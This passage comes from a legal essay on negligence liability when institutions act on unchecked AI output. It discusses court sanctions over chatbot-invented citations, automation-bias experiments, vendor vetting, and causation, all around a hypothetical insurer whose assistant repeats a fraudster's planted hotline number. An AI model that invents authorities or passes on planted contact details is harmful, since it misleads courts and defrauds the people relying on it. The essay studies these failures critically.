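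Published error rates can also show that a risk was known. In 2025 an American appeal court cited Stanford research that put more than 200,000 legal questions to three general-purpose language models. When asked about a court's core ruling, the models hallucinated at least 75% of the time. The models dated from 2023, so the figure is no guide to current systems, but such research makes it hard for anyone to claim not to have known about hallucination. A low error rate for the system actually in use would help the defendant by reducing P, if somebody had measured it on the relevant task.

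### Lawyers and invented citations

Courts have considered the duty to verify AI output most often when lawyers cited precedents in court that a chatbot had invented. Judges had sanctioned lawyers in hundreds of such cases by April 2026, according to Cybersecurity Law & Strategy.

The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury. His lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and kept defending the citations after the court questioned whether the decisions existed. The New York federal court fined the lawyers $5,000. It saw nothing wrong with using a reliable AI tool but held that lawyers have a "gatekeeping role" and must ensure that their filings are accurate.

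In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court in London held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work. They must also check AI research done by someone else, just as they must check a trainee's work. In one of the two cases the court heard together, a solicitor had relied on his own client's AI research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist.

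In the other case, a barrister representing a homeless man against Haringey council cited five non-existent decisions. When the council's solicitor could not find them, the man's law centre sent a reply, drafted by the barrister, that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". The law centre, a small charity, had never routinely checked barristers' citations. An earlier judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. The barrister denied using AI, and that judge did not decide whether she had, but he said it would have been negligent to use AI text without checking it.

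The law centre was in a similar position to the insurer. It passed on a specialist's work, and nobody there had thought that the cases might be invented. It still had to pay, partly because it responded badly after the council raised the alarm.

The problem continued after *Ayinde*, even at large firms. In *Cork v Smith* (2026), the High Court was hearing a routine application to transfer insolvency cases from one practitioner to another. The judge asked the law firm Pinsent Masons what power he had to make part of the order. The firm replied with a purported quotation from an insolvency rule that expressly gave him the power. He looked up the rule on the government's legislation website and found that it contained nothing of the kind. When he asked for an explanation, the firm told him that the words were a summary and "not intended as a direct quotation", although its first letter had introduced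 them with "provides as follows" and set them in italics.

Clarkslegal's *Litigation and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the junior lawyer responsible had used a tool the firm was piloting. The tool had repeatedly warned the lawyer to verify its answers, according to Gatehouse Chambers' *The Ghost in the Machine*. The Law Gazette reports that AI also produced the second letter, and that the judge found that the junior had "almost entirely outsourced the thinking process" while two senior lawyers failed to supervise. The judge publicly admonished the firm and the two senior lawyers. SCC Online's *Verify Before You File* (2026) notes that he might have treated the mistake as a regrettable error that caused no real harm if he had received a candid explanation and an apology.

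A warning and supervision therefore achieved nothing, because nobody opened the legislation. Gatehouse Chambers report that, in another 2026 decision, the Upper Tribunal said a supervisor who lets a junior's false citations through is likely to be more culpable than the junior. An institution can expect little sympathy if it blames the employee who approved the AI output.

### Courts and opponents who did not notice

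Sometimes the other side could have caught the error, as in *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025). The California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the appellant's opening brief were fabricated. Her lawyer said he had not known that AI could invent authorities. The judges believed him but ordered him to pay $10,000 to the court because he had plainly not read the cases he cited.

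The opposing lawyers asked for their fees but received none. They had not alerted the court to the fabrications and seemed to have learned of them only from the court's order. LawSites' *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) suggests that this may be the first decision to touch on a duty to detect an opponent's fake citations. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer’s Duty* (2025) treats checking an opponent's citations as a way to protect oneself financially.

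The court refused to compensate people who had not noticed the problem, adding that they had filed no evidence of their fees. It did not declare a duty, but the decision suggests that a party who could easily have checked may recover less. That would matter if the victim of an AI error were another business with its own records.

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals reviewed a trial court order that relied on two non-existent cases. A wife had asked the trial court to reopen her divorce, saying that her husband had not made a proper effort to find her before the case went ahead without her, and the judge refused. The order appeared to be the work of the husband's lawyer, who had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. American judges often ask the winning side to draft an order for them to sign, and this judge evidently signed without looking up the cases.

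On appeal, the wife pointed out that the cases did not exist. The husband's lawyer ignored the point and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were either fictitious or irrelevant. The brief cited one of the invented cases to support a request that the wife pay the husband's legal fees. The appeal court set the order aside, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the maximum its rules allowed. It suspected AI but made no finding about how the fake cases had got into the order.

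This case comes closer than the other citation cases to an institution acting on unchecked output while someone else benefits. The trial court was the institution, the husband gained and the wife lost. But nothing in the decision shows that the husband or his lawyer knew the cases were false when the judge signed the order, so neither was proved to be an exploiter. The wife's remedy was a new hearing. She could not have sued the judge for carelessness, because American judges are immune from damages claims over their rulings.

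### Why a sanction is different from damages

These cases are good evidence of what careful people do, but they do not establish that a careless person must compensate a victim. A sanction enforces lawyers' duty to the court. A judge can impose a sanction even if nobody has lost money, and may set the amount to deter others. To win damages, the policyholder must prove that the insurer owed them a duty and that its carelessness caused their loss.

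The £2,000 orders in *Ayinde* came closer to compensation. English courts can make a lawyer pay "wasted costs" if the lawyer acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently, the conduct caused another party unnecessary legal costs, and it is just to make the order. The remedy covers only the cost of the litigation, so it would not repay $100,000 lost to a fraudster.

Clients can sue their own lawyers for negligence, and Gatehouse Chambers expect judges' criticism to encourage such claims. The client must show that proper research would have led to a better result. The appellant in *Noland* would struggle to show this, because the court considered her arguments despite the fake quotations and found them wholly without merit. Suing the lawyer is even harder for an opponent, because lawyers rarely owe the other side a duty of care.

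The citation cases help the policyholder most on breach. They show that someone who can quickly check AI output against an authoritative source should do so, and that not knowing about hallucinations is no excuse. Checking a telephone number against a directory is easier than reading a judgment. But the analogy is limited because lawyers have special obligations to the court, and judges may demand more of them than of a company running a help desk.

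### Banks' security procedures

American banks have long had a written standard for checking instructions that may come from thieves. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, the bank normally bears the loss when a fraudster sends a payment order in a business customer's name. It can shift the loss to the customer if the two had agreed on a *commercially reasonable* security procedure and the bank followed it and accepted the order in good faith.

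Under section 4A-202, a judge decides whether the bank's security procedure was commercially reasonable. The judge considers the customer's wishes, what the bank knew about the customer's usual payments, any alternatives the bank offered, and the procedures that similar banks and customers generally use. The procedure does not have to be the best available.

*Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012) shows that a bank can have good fraud-detection software and still fail to protect a customer. Over seven days in May 2009, thieves used a building company's login details to send six payments totalling $588,851. The bank recovered or blocked all but about $345,000. Its software had given the first fraudulent payment a risk score of 790, when the company's normal payments scored between 10 and 214. Nobody at the bank was monitoring the scores or called the customer.

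The bank had also set its system to ask security questions for every payment over $1. The customer had to type the answers so often that thieves using software to record its keystrokes had many more chances to capture them. The federal appeals court held that the procedure as a whole was not commercially reasonable, and the bank later settled.

A bank that offers a good security check may be protected from liability if the customer turns it down. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), thieves stole $440,000 from a company that had twice declined a system requiring two employees to approve each payment. A federal appeals court ruled for the bank.

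Article 4A would not help the policyholder directly, because it concerns orders that the customer did not authorise, and most consumer transfers fall under other laws. But the reasoning in *Patco* applies well here. If the insurer's software had flagged the hotline number as missing from the directory, but nobody had read the log containing the warning, the insurer would be worse off than if it had never bought the software, because it would have paid for a precaution and not used it.

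### How well people catch AI errors

Experiments give little reason to assume that a human checking AI output will notice a mistake, though companies often answer concerns about AI by promising to keep a "human in the loop".

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time, those with moderate experience 25%, and even the most experienced only 46%.

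Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a small randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult both AI recommendations and conventional medical sources. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others.

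Better AI can also make people less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job applications each, with AI tools of differing quality. Recruiters given better AI spent less time on the applications and judged them less accurately than those given worse AI. This complicates the Hand formula, because a vendor that improves its system reduces errors but may also reduce the share that reviewers catch.

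Shaw and Nave (2026) found a similar pattern among ordinary people in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Participants answered reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that the researchers had set to be right on some questions and wrong on others. Their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. In a later experiment, paying participants for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback did not eliminate the effect.

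Unlike these tasks, comparing a telephone number with a directory requires no judgment, so an employee with the directory open should do much better than a radiologist looking at an ambiguous image. But an employee who sees only the assistant's answer cannot tell a fraudster's number from a real one, however attentive they are.

### Whether nominal review is enough

Under the Hand formula, human review of AI output counts only for the loss it prevents, so a company can't establish reasonable care just by showing that a person approved every answer. Suppose the insurer had no checking software and relied on employees who caught one false number in five. Each review would cost $4 and prevent $0.40 of expected loss, while the comparison that the insurer failed to buy would have cost $0.50 and prevented $1.80. Spending more on review would not excuse the insurer for leaving out the cheaper and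 more effective check.

The experiments also affect the narrower review of one answer in 50, which was worthwhile only if it caught more than 40% of the remaining errors. It would just meet that threshold if reviewers caught errors as often as the most experienced radiologists did, but would miss it if they did only as well as the least experienced. An insurer can't take its reviewers' detection rate from radiology, but it could measure that rate by slipping known errors into the queue. Airports already test security staff this way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage.

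A court should therefore give less weight to whether a human approved the answer than to whether that person had an independent source to check it against, enough time, and the authority to stop it. The JOLT Digest article warns that the reviewer may become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for a badly designed system. If the insurer had one employee approve a thousand answers an hour, its managers' decision to organise the work that way is more plausibly the breach than the employee's failure to spot one false number.

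Records also matter. Hughes-Williams and Brain (2026), in *Legal statement on liability for AI harms*, report that Vos has repeatedly advised lawyers and judges to check AI output and keep a clear audit trail showing that they did. An institution without records may find it hard to prove that it checked anything. Mandagere adds that English courts may treat a claimant's evidence generously, and a defendant's critically, where the defendant's own breach has made the facts hard to prove. The Legal Statement suggests that this could apply to a professional who should have written down why they thought an output was reliable but did not.

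### Negligence in not using AI

Professionals may also be negligent for failing to use AI at all. The Legal Statement gives the examples of a radiologist who ignores a system that is effective at finding tumours and a solicitor who does not advise a client to consider AI tools for reviewing a large volume of documents. In both cases the test is the ordinary one of whether a reasonable professional in the same field would have used the tool. Vos had already raised the possibility in a speech in March 2024.

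Clyde & Co acknowledge that this may seem to conflict with the demand for human oversight, particularly where a system is more accurate than the clinician overseeing it. A doctor who overrules such a system whenever the two disagree may leave the patient worse off, but a doctor who always defers to it is not really reviewing its output. *Bolam* permits different approaches while professional opinion is divided, and *Bolitho* allows a court to reject one that makes no sense. A radiologist who reads the scan first and then looks again wherever the system disagrees could probably defend that method under both tests.

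Once comparison software is cheap and reliable, an insurer that still relies on employees to read through its assistant's answers could be negligent for not using it, just as the tug owner was for not supplying a radio.

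## Choosing and supervising the AI vendor

The insurer in the hotline case may reply that it left the assistant to a specialist because it knows about insurance, not software. That defence can succeed because someone who hires an *independent contractor*, a business that does the work in its own way, is generally not liable for the contractor's carelessness, whereas an employer is generally liable for an employee's. If an electrician drops a tool on a passer-by, the passer-by ordinarily has to sue the electrician, not the homeowner.

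The homeowner is still responsible for their own carelessness, which may include hiring an electrician with a known record of accidents. American lawyers call this *negligent selection* or negligent hiring. A few duties are also *non-delegable*, so whoever owes them stays liable for a contractor's fault, however carefully they chose the contractor.

### Negligent selection

Most American states recognise negligent selection, and their courts often define it by section 411 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. A claimant has to show that:

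1. The hirer engaged the contractor for work that risked physical harm unless someone did it skilfully and carefully, or to perform a duty that the hirer owed to others.
2. The contractor was not competent and careful.
3. The hirer did not take reasonable care in choosing the contractor.
4. The claimant suffered physical harm because of the very shortcoming that made the choice careless.

*Alonzo v. Menholt*, which the Minnesota Supreme Court decided in July 2024, involved a large farm that had hired a smaller one to haul its sugar beets. One of the smaller farm's drivers, Alberto Lopez, crossed the centre line near the end of a night shift and hit Pedro Alonzo's truck. Lopez had a suspended licence and several convictions for driving while impaired. The smaller farm had hired him without interviewing him or checking his driving record, and the larger farm had never asked how its contractor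 chose drivers.

The court recognised the tort and said that the care required depends on the danger and difficulty of the work. For simple work with little risk, a hirer may assume that a contractor with a good reputation is competent. For highly dangerous work that needs special skill, the hirer may have to investigate the contractor's reputation and even its competence. The justices split evenly on whether Alonzo had enough evidence to go to trial, so the lower court's ruling for the larger farm stood.

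The trial judge had thought that the larger farm's duty covered its choice of contractor but not the contractor's choice of driver. An insurer could similarly argue that it had to vet its vendor but not the company whose model the vendor used.

The fourth element excludes many claims. Suppose a proper inquiry would have revealed that the vendor stored its customers' data insecurely. An insurer that hired the vendor without that inquiry might be liable for a data leak, but not for the false hotline, because poor data security had nothing to do with the planted number.

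### Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II

The most prominent recent decision on negligent selection is the US Supreme Court's *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC*, issued on 14 May 2026. Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck veered off course and hit his tractor-trailer, which was stopped at the side of an Illinois road. The truck's driver worked for Caribe Transport, and C.H. Robinson, a broker that matches companies' freight with trucking firms, had arranged the shipment.

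Montgomery sued the broker C.H. Robinson as well as the driver and the trucking firm Caribe. He alleged that Caribe had only a "conditional" safety rating when C.H. Robinson hired it, because federal regulators had found problems with its drivers' qualifications and working hours, its vehicle maintenance and its crash rate. He claimed that the broker knew or should have known that hiring Caribe was likely to cause accidents.

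The lower courts rejected the claim without deciding whether the broker had been careless. They held that federal law *preempted*, or overrode, the state law on which the claim relied. A 1994 Act bars states from enforcing laws related to the prices, routes or services of trucking firms and brokers, but preserves their authority over safety "with respect to motor vehicles". Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, held that this exception covered Montgomery's claim because a duty to choose a trucking firm carefully concerns motor vehicles, most obviously the trucks that will carry the goods.

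The Court decided only the preemption question. It did not say how thoroughly a broker must vet a trucking firm or whether C.H. Robinson had done enough, and the case did not involve AI. The Court mentioned section 411 once, to describe the kind of duty these claims enforce.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, said more about vetting in a separate opinion that does not bind other courts. He thought the case was close and did not expect brokers to be routinely liable for truck accidents. He wrote that brokers who acted reasonably and used reputable firms should be able to defend themselves, and that the proximate cause requirement should protect them from excessive liability. Montgomery's own lawyer had told the Court that a broker would have no problem "if it's asking the hard questions of the carrier".

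Kavanaugh accepted that trucking firms are best placed to monitor their own drivers and that brokers may often struggle to compare firms' safety. Even brokers who win in court will have legal and insurance costs, which consumers will partly pay through higher prices. But brokers sometimes learn that a firm is dangerous, and the threat of liability gives them a reason not to hire it.

Much of this applies to an insurer that buys an AI assistant. The insurer can't see inside the vendor's model, but it can ask how the vendor tested it. Its task is harder in one respect, because it will seldom find an official rating for an AI assistant like the federal safety rating a broker can look up for a trucking firm.

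### How far a hirer must investigate

Hospitals provide some of the most detailed examples of vetting, because many American hospitals let self-employed doctors treat patients on their premises. If a hospital carelessly approves an unfit doctor, a patient may sue it for *negligent credentialing*, which the Minnesota Supreme Court regards as closely related to negligent selection.

In *Johnson v. Misericordia Community Hospital* (1981), a surgeon damaged a nerve and an artery while removing a pin fragment from James Johnson's hip, leaving the thigh permanently paralysed. On his application, the surgeon had skipped the questions about malpractice insurance and falsely stated that no other hospital had restricted his right to operate. Nobody at the hospital followed this up. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a verdict that put 80% of the blame on the hospital. It held that a hospital should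 at least check an applicant's licence, ask about malpractice claims and lost privileges elsewhere, and consult colleagues whom the applicant had not named as referees.

A few enquiries about a vendor may not be enough, as Judge James Wechsler explained in *Talbott v. Roswell Hospital Corp* (2008). An air ambulance company wanted to base a helicopter at a New Mexico hospital. The hospital executive who negotiated the deal telephoned one Arizona hospital that had used the company, and otherwise relied on the company's federal and state licences. In October 2001 the helicopter crashed on an orientation flight for police officers and killed one of them, Damon Talbott. A jury found the hospital partly liable. An expert had testified that the hospital could very easily have discovered the company's problems by consulting someone who knew about aviation.

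The New Mexico Court of Appeals upheld the verdict. It held that a licence does not necessarily prove competence when the work is dangerous, and left the jury to decide how much investigation was reasonable. An insurer that relies on a vendor's security certificate or famous name takes a similar risk, because neither shows that the assistant gives out the right telephone numbers. If nobody at the insurer knows how to test an assistant, the insurer may have to hire someone who does.

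### Applying the doctrine to AI vendors

Section 411 concerns contractors hired to do work, and buying a product such as a tractor does not amount to hiring its manufacturer. An AI vendor may resemble either. A vendor that runs the assistant on its own servers, adapts it to the insurer's business and keeps updating it is doing continuing work under a contract, so a court could readily call it a contractor. An insurer that downloads a free model and runs it on its own computers has not hired anyone. A standard software licence falls between these two cases.

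A court may not need to settle the point, because carelessly choosing a tool can also be ordinary negligence. As Mandagere explains, the UK Legal Statement treats the choice of system as part of breach. A court may ask whether the defendant took reasonable steps to select a model, and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all.

Section 411's limit to physical harm is a more serious obstacle. The Restatement defines physical harm as impairment of a person's body, land or goods, which does not include money sent to a fraudster. The policyholder's $100,000 claim therefore falls outside the section unless a court extends it. The result could be different if the assistant gave a fraudster's number as the emergency medical line for a travel policy, and a sick traveller therefore reached hospital too late.

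The policyholder can still use the insurer's careless choice as evidence of breach in a claim for negligent misstatement, which covers financial loss. Putting an untested assistant on its website would be one way the insurer failed to take care that the number was right.

Under the Restatement, as Wechsler quotes it, a competent contractor has the "knowledge, skill, experience, and available equipment" that the work obviously requires. One wrong answer does not prove that the vendor was incompetent, any more than one crash proves that a trucking firm is unfit. Better evidence of incompetence would be that the vendor had never tested the assistant on contact details, had ignored reports of planted numbers, or had a much higher error rate than its competitors on the same questions.

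The North Carolina jury instruction in the UNC School of Government's *Employment Relationship* requires the claimant to prove that the contractor was incompetent when the defendant hired it. A trucking firm's safety record usually changes slowly, but a vendor can replace the model behind an assistant overnight, so an assistant that passed every test when the insurer chose it may fail them months later. The insurer may then have chosen well, and the policyholder would have to show that the insurer supervised the vendor badly.

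### The Rite Aid case

The most detailed public account of poor vetting and monitoring of an AI system is a December 2023 complaint by the FTC (2023), which enforces US federal consumer protection law. The FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition without reasonable safeguards. The system compared the faces of customers on store cameras with a database of suspected shoplifters and other "persons of interest", and sent an alert to employees' phones when it found a match. Most database entries carried instructions to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

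Rite Aid obtained the technology from two vendors. According to the FTC, it did not ask the first vendor whether anyone had tested the system's accuracy, and it signed a contract in which the vendor disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. It tried the system in a few stores before expanding but did not measure how often the matches were wrong. When it changed vendors, it again obtained no test results. A written company policy from 2016 required new vendors to answer questions about data security, but the FTC alleged that Rite Aid often neglected this vetting too.

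Such a disclaimer does not protect Rite Aid from its customers' claims. If anything, it helps a customer's case, because it shows that Rite Aid was told in writing that the matches might be wrong.

The alleged failures of supervision were just as serious. One entry in the database set off more than 900 alerts in five days, at over 130 stores from New York to Los Angeles. Employees were supposed to record the outcome of every alert, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they left about two thirds blank. The alerts generally did not show the system's confidence score, and the training barely mentioned false matches. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. They also called the police about a Black woman after the system matched her with a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

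Rite Aid settled the case without a trial. It disagreed with the allegations about facial recognition, as Progressive Grocer reported, but the settlement banned it from using the technology for five years. The FTC brought the case under a federal law against unfair business practices, which customers cannot use to sue for damages. The complaint is therefore not a ruling on negligence, and no court tested its facts. It is still a useful list of what a careful buyer would do:

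- ask the vendor for test results
- measure errors during a trial period
- train the employees who act on the output
- record how often the system is wrong after launch
- remove anything that repeatedly causes errors

None of these steps requires access to the vendor's code.

### Non-delegable duties

An institution that chose and supervised its vendor well has a good defence to a claim of negligent selection, but not to a claim for breach of a non-delegable duty. A non-delegable duty requires the institution to be careful itself, as an ordinary duty of care does, and also to ensure that anyone who does the work for it is careful.

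The leading English case concerned a school swimming lesson in July 2000, in which a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury. The education authority did not employ the swimming teacher or the lifeguard. An independent business supplied them both. The Supreme Court held that the authority had assumed a duty to ensure that the lesson was carefully run, so it would be liable if either of them had been negligent. Lord Sumption (2013), in *Woodland v Essex County Council*, listed five features of such cases:

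1. The claimant is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection, such as a child, a patient, a prisoner or a care home resident.
2. The claimant was already in the defendant's custody or care, under a relationship that gave the defendant a positive duty to protect them.
3. The claimant has no control over how the defendant performs that duty.
4. The defendant has handed part of the duty to a third party, along with the care or control of the claimant that goes with it.
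5. The third party was negligent in performing that part of the duty.

Sumption observed that schools had once used their own employees for most of this work and would have been vicariously liable for them. Lady Hale, another of the judges, thought the public would be perplexed if an injured pupil's claim depended on whether the school employed the lifeguard or hired a contractor. She added that large organisations may now outsource their responsibilities to much poorer businesses with little or no insurance. Her argument has some force for AI too. A hospital is vicariously liable if a radiologist it employs carelessly misses a tumour, and patients might be equally perplexed to lose that protection because the hospital had bought software to do the same job.

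But Sumption also stressed that non-delegable duties are exceptional and warned of the need to keep "the exception from eating up the rule". A high level of risk is not enough to create one. The duty also does not arise where the defendant only had to arrange a service, not provide it. He gave the example of an education authority that hired a taxi firm to take children to school and was not liable for the firm's negligence.

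### The NHS diagnostic tool

Mills & Reeve note that the final version of the UK Legal Statement covers non-delegable duties, which the consultation draft left out. In the Statement's example, an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, buys an AI diagnostic tool from a developer, and a defect in the tool harms a patient. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care it has undertaken to provide. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the trust is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. It may be able to recover some of what it pays from the developer.

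The example is persuasive if the developer was careless, but the outcome is less clear if nobody was. Sumption's fifth feature requires negligence by the third party, and software cannot be negligent. Any diagnostic tool will miss some tumours, even if its developer built and tested it well and the hospital used it properly. A patient harmed by such an error may have no claim, because a duty to ensure that others take care does not guarantee the right diagnosis.

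A trust could also argue that it had bought equipment rather than delegated anything. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a metal tool splintered and injured a workman's eye. The House of Lords held that his employer was not liable for the manufacturer's negligence, because it had bought the tool from a reputable supplier and could not have discovered the defect. Parliament reversed that rule for employees in 1969, but not for patients. A developer that sells scan-reading software never has a patient in its care, so it looks more like the toolmaker than the lifeguard.

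The best reply is that the software does part of the diagnosing, whereas the metal tool did none of the workman's thinking. A court might well accept this, particularly if the software replaced a doctor's reading of the scan. It would be less likely to accept it if a doctor read every scan and used the software only as a second opinion.

### The insurer and its vendor

In the hotline case, the policyholder would first have to show that proper vetting would have exposed the problem. Suppose the assistant often took telephone numbers from the open web and gave a wrong one in 2% of its answers to questions about contact details. If the insurer had tried 200 such questions before launch, it would have had about a 98% chance of catching at least one error (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). The failure to test would then be a likely cause of the loss. If the assistant made the error only once in 50,000 answers, the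 same test would have had a 0.4% chance of catching it. A careful insurer would almost certainly have chosen the same vendor, so the failure to test would not have caused the loss.

Random questions are also a poor way to look for fraud, because a fraudster may plant the number after the test. The insurer could have tested for the underlying weakness by putting a dummy number on a test web page and checking whether the assistant repeated it. It could have rerun the test whenever the vendor changed the model, if the contract required the vendor to announce changes. A reasonable insurer would be more likely to take these steps once such scams had become widely known.

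A non-delegable duty in tort is unlikely to help the policyholder. Lord Sumption did not rule out such duties for financial loss, but an adult who asks a question on a website is not in the insurer's custody or care. Someone who handed over their life savings to a fraudster may be vulnerable in the everyday sense, but they do not depend on the insurer as a child in a school swimming lesson depends on the school.

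The policyholder has a better argument under the insurance policy. Sumption explained that a business that contracts to do work carefully is normally taken to promise that anyone it uses will also do the work carefully. If the policy obliges the insurer to help customers make claims, the insurer could be in breach because its vendor was careless, even if it chose the vendor well. The policyholder would still have to identify carelessness by the vendor or the insurer.

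*Selection of Independent Contractor Liability* explains that American law also recognises non-delegable duties, which come from statutes, contracts or the common law. In *Walter v. Simmons* (1991), for example, the Arizona Court of Appeals held that an insurer cannot delegate its duty to treat policyholders in good faith. But bad faith generally requires worse conduct than carelessness, so an insurer that honestly passed on a false number would probably not breach that duty.

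Choosing an excellent vendor would not excuse the insurer for failing to check the assistant's answers against its own directory. The insurer could have done this whichever vendor it hired, and the vendor may never have had a copy of the directory.

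## Whether the exploiter's act releases the institution

The insurer is liable in negligence for carelessly leaving the hotline number unchecked only if that carelessness caused the policyholder's $100,000 loss. The insurer can argue that a check would have made no difference. It can also argue that the fraudster took the money, and that a deliberate crime should end the responsibility of anyone who was only careless beforehand.

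### Whether a check would have prevented the loss

In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a night watchman who had drunk tea laced with arsenic went to a casualty department. The doctor on duty sent him home without examining him, and he died a few hours later. The doctor had been careless, but the claim failed because treatment would have come too late to save him.

The policyholder likewise has to show that a check would have changed the outcome. That means showing that the check would have exposed the false number, that someone at the insurer would have removed it before the call, and that the right number would have kept the policyholder away from the fraudster. Even with the right number, a policyholder who couldn't get through to the insurer might have looked for another number and found the fraudster anyway. Marcia Hannon, the traveller whose card company stopped a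 $4,500 charge, turned to Google only after finding that the number on her tickets no longer worked and that 47 people were ahead of her in the airline's chat queue, as Couch-Friedman reports.

The problem is harder when a check catches only some errors. Suppose the insurer carelessly failed to have employees review the riskiest answers, and that this review would have caught 46% of the errors the software missed. That rate was enough to make the review worthwhile in the earlier example. Of every 100 policyholders who then lose money, the review would have saved 46, but each of the 100 can show only a 46% chance of being one of them. That falls short of the balance of probabilities, so all 100 claims fail. If the review would have caught 60%, all 100 claims would succeed, including those of the 40 people it would not have helped.

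English courts sometimes award damages for a lost chance when a financial claim depends on what an outsider would have done, as in *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995). This is unlikely to help the policyholder here, because the reviewers would have been the insurer's own staff. The policyholder would do better to rely on the failure to check the number against the directory, which would almost certainly have caught it.

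### Proving what an opaque system would have done

The directory argument does not depend on how the assistant works internally. But if the policyholder claims that the insurer set the assistant up badly, they may have to prove what it would have answered with a different setup. The UK Legal Statement accepts that this answer may be impossible to reconstruct, though it does not regard the problem as unique to AI. According to A&O Shearman, the Statement suggests that experts could run simulations with different inputs or guardrails.

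An expert could ask the assistant the policyholder's question 1,000 times with the insurer's original configuration, and another 1,000 times with an added rule that it may take telephone numbers only from the insurer's own pages. If the fraudster's number appeared 300 times in the first run and never in the second, the rule would very probably have prevented the loss.

The experiment works only if the expert can recreate the assistant as it was on the day of the call. The vendor may have replaced the model since then, and the planted web page may be gone. Even an unchanged system may give a different answer next time. According to Globes, when the Israeli researchers reported planted telephone numbers to OpenAI with documented examples, the company closed the report as "not reproducible" because a language model's responses vary from one query to the next.

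A claimant may meet the same reply in court, so records from the time are valuable. Enyo Law recommend preserving audit logs, metadata, test documents and model cards, which are developers' descriptions of what a model can and cannot do. The policyholder's own screenshot would prove that the assistant gave out the number. If the insurer kept no logs, a court may draw inferences against it.

The Statement also mentions a more radical solution, from *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002). Workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Scientists could not show whose asbestos had caused it, so the House of Lords accepted it as enough to prove that each careless employer had materially increased the risk. A&O Shearman notes that courts have not applied this rule outside personal injury, though some lawyers think they could.

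A recent case suggests that judges will be slow to extend the *Fairchild* rule. CMS's *Rehman & Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* describes a 2026 ruling against claimants who sued over Covid-19 infections in care homes. They could not link the infections to anyone's carelessness. The judge refused to treat an increased risk of infection as a contribution to the infection, and held that *Fairchild* did not apply. That rule is for cases where current science makes proof inherently impossible. A missing log or a replaced model is a different problem, because better record-keeping would have solved it.

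### Material contribution

*Material contribution to damage* is a separate rule for cases in which several wrongdoers contribute to a single harm. Mishcon de Reya explain that it applies when no one contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause the harm. The claimant then has to show only that the defendant's breach materially contributed to the harm. Courts have used the rule mainly in industrial disease and clinical negligence cases, but according to the Statement there is "no reason in principle" why it could not apply to AI.

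*New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) reports the Statement's example of two waste plants, one with only human staff and the other using an AI system. Both negligently discharge equal amounts of waste into a river, and together they push the pollution above a threshold. The ordinary but-for test may be enough here, because if both plants were needed to cross the threshold, stopping either one would have prevented the harm. The Statement's rule is more useful with three plants, any two of which would have crossed the threshold. Stopping just one plant would not have prevented the harm, so under the but-for test none of them caused it. The Restatement (Third) of Torts treats this problem similarly, by counting an act as a cause if it was part of any combination that would have been enough to cause the harm.

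The policyholder does not normally need this rule, because a loss can have more than one but-for cause. The policyholder would have kept the money if the insurer had checked the number, and also if the fraudster had been honest. The rule could matter if a suspicious policyholder would call only a number that appeared in at least two places, and found this one in three: the insurer's assistant, a search engine's AI summary and a price-comparison site's chatbot. If all three businesses had been careless, each could argue that the policyholder would still have called because of the other two. This is realistic, since one of the Israeli researchers told Globes that people fully trust a number when an AI system states it as fact and several sources confirm it.

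The policyholder would still be asking a court to extend the rule to purely financial loss. LexisNexis' *Zgonec-Rozej v Pereira* (2025) reports on a psychiatric negligence case about a suicide in which the Court of Appeal confirmed that material contribution has narrow limits and that the but-for test remains primary.

### When a deliberate crime breaks the chain

If the policyholder proves factual causation, the insurer can still argue that the fraudster's crime relieves it of liability. Courts usually treat an outsider's free and deliberate wrong as an intervening act that breaks the chain of causation. In *Lamb v Camden* (1981), a council's contractors broke a water main beside a London house. The water undermined the foundations and the tenant left. Squatters then moved in and did about £30,000 of damage. The council was liable for the damage to the foundations, but the Court of Appeal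 held that it was not liable for the squatters' damage.

An early American case shows why it matters that the act was deliberate. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge* (1910), a railway's tank car derailed and spilled petrol into a street, and a man struck a match that caused an explosion. Kentucky's highest court said the railway could be liable if he had struck it carelessly, but not if he had meant to start a fire.

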